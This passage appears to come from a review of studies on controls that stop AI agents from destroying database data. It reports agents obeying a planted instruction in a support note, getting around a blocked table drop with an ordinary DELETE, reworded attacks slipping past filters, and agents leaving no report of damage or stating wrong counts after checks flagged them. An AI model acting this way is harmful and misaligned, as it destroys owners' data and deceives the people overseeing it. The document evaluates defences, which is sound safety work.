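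*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) came closest to testing a full set of controls on databases. The researchers, who develop a database tool called LibreDB Studio, built an artificial shop with separate production and staging data. They marked every 50th production row as protected and checked which protected rows they could recover after each mistake.

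In the first experiment, scripts rather than an AI model made the mistakes. Kaya and colleagues compared a restricted role with a filter that searched queries for dangerous patterns. The role could add, change and delete rows, but could not drop tables or alter their structure. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, 53 mistakes destroyed protected rows when neither control was present. The table shows how many of these each control prevented.

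| Mistake | Total | Restricted role | Filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or similar object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing the database's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table with a found credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
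| Using a known way around the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table inside a transaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All mistakes | 53 | 29 (55%) | 38 (72%) | 41 (77%) |

The percentages depend on which mistakes were in the test. The two controls together would catch every mistake if an assistant only dropped tables, but none if it only ran staging cleanups on production. The filter's results are also inflated, because Kaya and colleagues wrote its rules and the mistakes in the same week. For example, one rule blocks updates without a WHERE clause, and the mass updates in the test had no WHERE clause.

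When Kaya and colleagues followed each vendor's minimum instructions for backups, they recovered the protected rows after every mistake, including those that neither the role nor the filter would have stopped. However, conditions were ideal, with a fresh backup and no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one mistake had created, so staff should check the list of accounts after an incident.

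### The same role with live agents

In the second experiment, small open models that can run on a laptop carried out tasks with hidden hazards. Some tasks were vague, such as a request to clean up staging. Another included a support note with a planted instruction to delete cancelled orders. The main comparison used four models on nine database systems.

On PostgreSQL, agents with the default administrator login permanently destroyed protected rows in 59 of 432 trials. With the restricted role, they did so in 22, a fall of 63%. But many of the prevented losses affected only a backup copy of the orders table. When Kaya and colleagues counted only original rows, they found losses in 21 trials with either login. The restricted role therefore looks quite effective or useless depending on whether losing the backup copy counts as harm.

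About half of the 21 losses came from the planted instruction, which the role didn't block because it still let agents delete rows. In the task about freeing disk space, the database refused to drop or empty a table, but the agent then deleted rows from that table with an ordinary DELETE in 6 of 36 paired trials. On Valkey, a key-value database, the role reduced the number of trials that lost original data from 48 to none, because it withheld the commands that had caused nearly all of those losses.

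Kaya and colleagues also checked whether the role wrongly blocked ordinary tasks. It lowered success on them by at most nine percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically clear. On Valkey and two other systems, the models completed no more than 26% of ordinary tasks even with full permissions, so the test could not have detected a large drop there.

Harmful attempts were hard to count even in a laboratory. The study's automatic measure flagged any statement that deleted or updated data, so it flagged 90% of the trials of one harmless task that asked for a small deletion. A company would inflate its catch rate in the same way if it counted every refused DELETE as a prevented incident.

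In at least 20% of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns before reporting. An owner who relied on the agent's report might not discover the loss for weeks, if at all.

These results come from small models and only about a dozen independent tasks per database system. They are better evidence of which mistakes the role permits than of how often a current commercial agent would make them.

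### Tests built from incidents and other seeded faults

Wang and colleagues used more capable models and started from real incident reports. For each incident, they built an offline copy of the situation and a second version without the hazard that reportedly caused the incident. In their copy of the SaaStr case, software tests use the production database, while in the second version they use a temporary one. Current models wiped production data in about half of the runs where tests used the production database and in none of the 15 runs with a temporary one.

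Across 108 such reconstructions, five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was absent. These rates come only from situations chosen because an agent had already failed in them, so they cannot be used as failure rates for everyday work.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences. Checks on the text of an action let some reworded attacks through, while no harm occurred with either data-flow tracking or user confirmation. But confirmation works only if the user refuses the harmful action, and the testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts refused only 14% of dangerous commands. Adding a warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but someone has to know about the hazard already to write such a warning.

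In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which covers 580 scenarios in six areas of agent work, three safeguards together corrected 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The low false-positive rate makes them practical to use, but they left about four in five failures uncorrected. *DiagDBench* (2026) is more closely related to databases, but it plants faults to test whether agents can diagnose and repair them and doesn't measure what protective controls stop.

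Wrong answers are harder to catch than destructive commands. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested seven open models with tools that failed without an error message. With no safeguard, the agents reported a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. Asking the model to review its own result barely changed that rate. Extra queries could reveal the problem, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs where a check flagged it.

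Software that enforced the check mostly made the agent answer that it could not determine the count. This prevented many wrong answers, but the share of correct answers in the faulty runs also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. In the shop, a manager would more often get no sales figure for March. That is safer than getting a wrong one, but someone would still have to find the number by hand.
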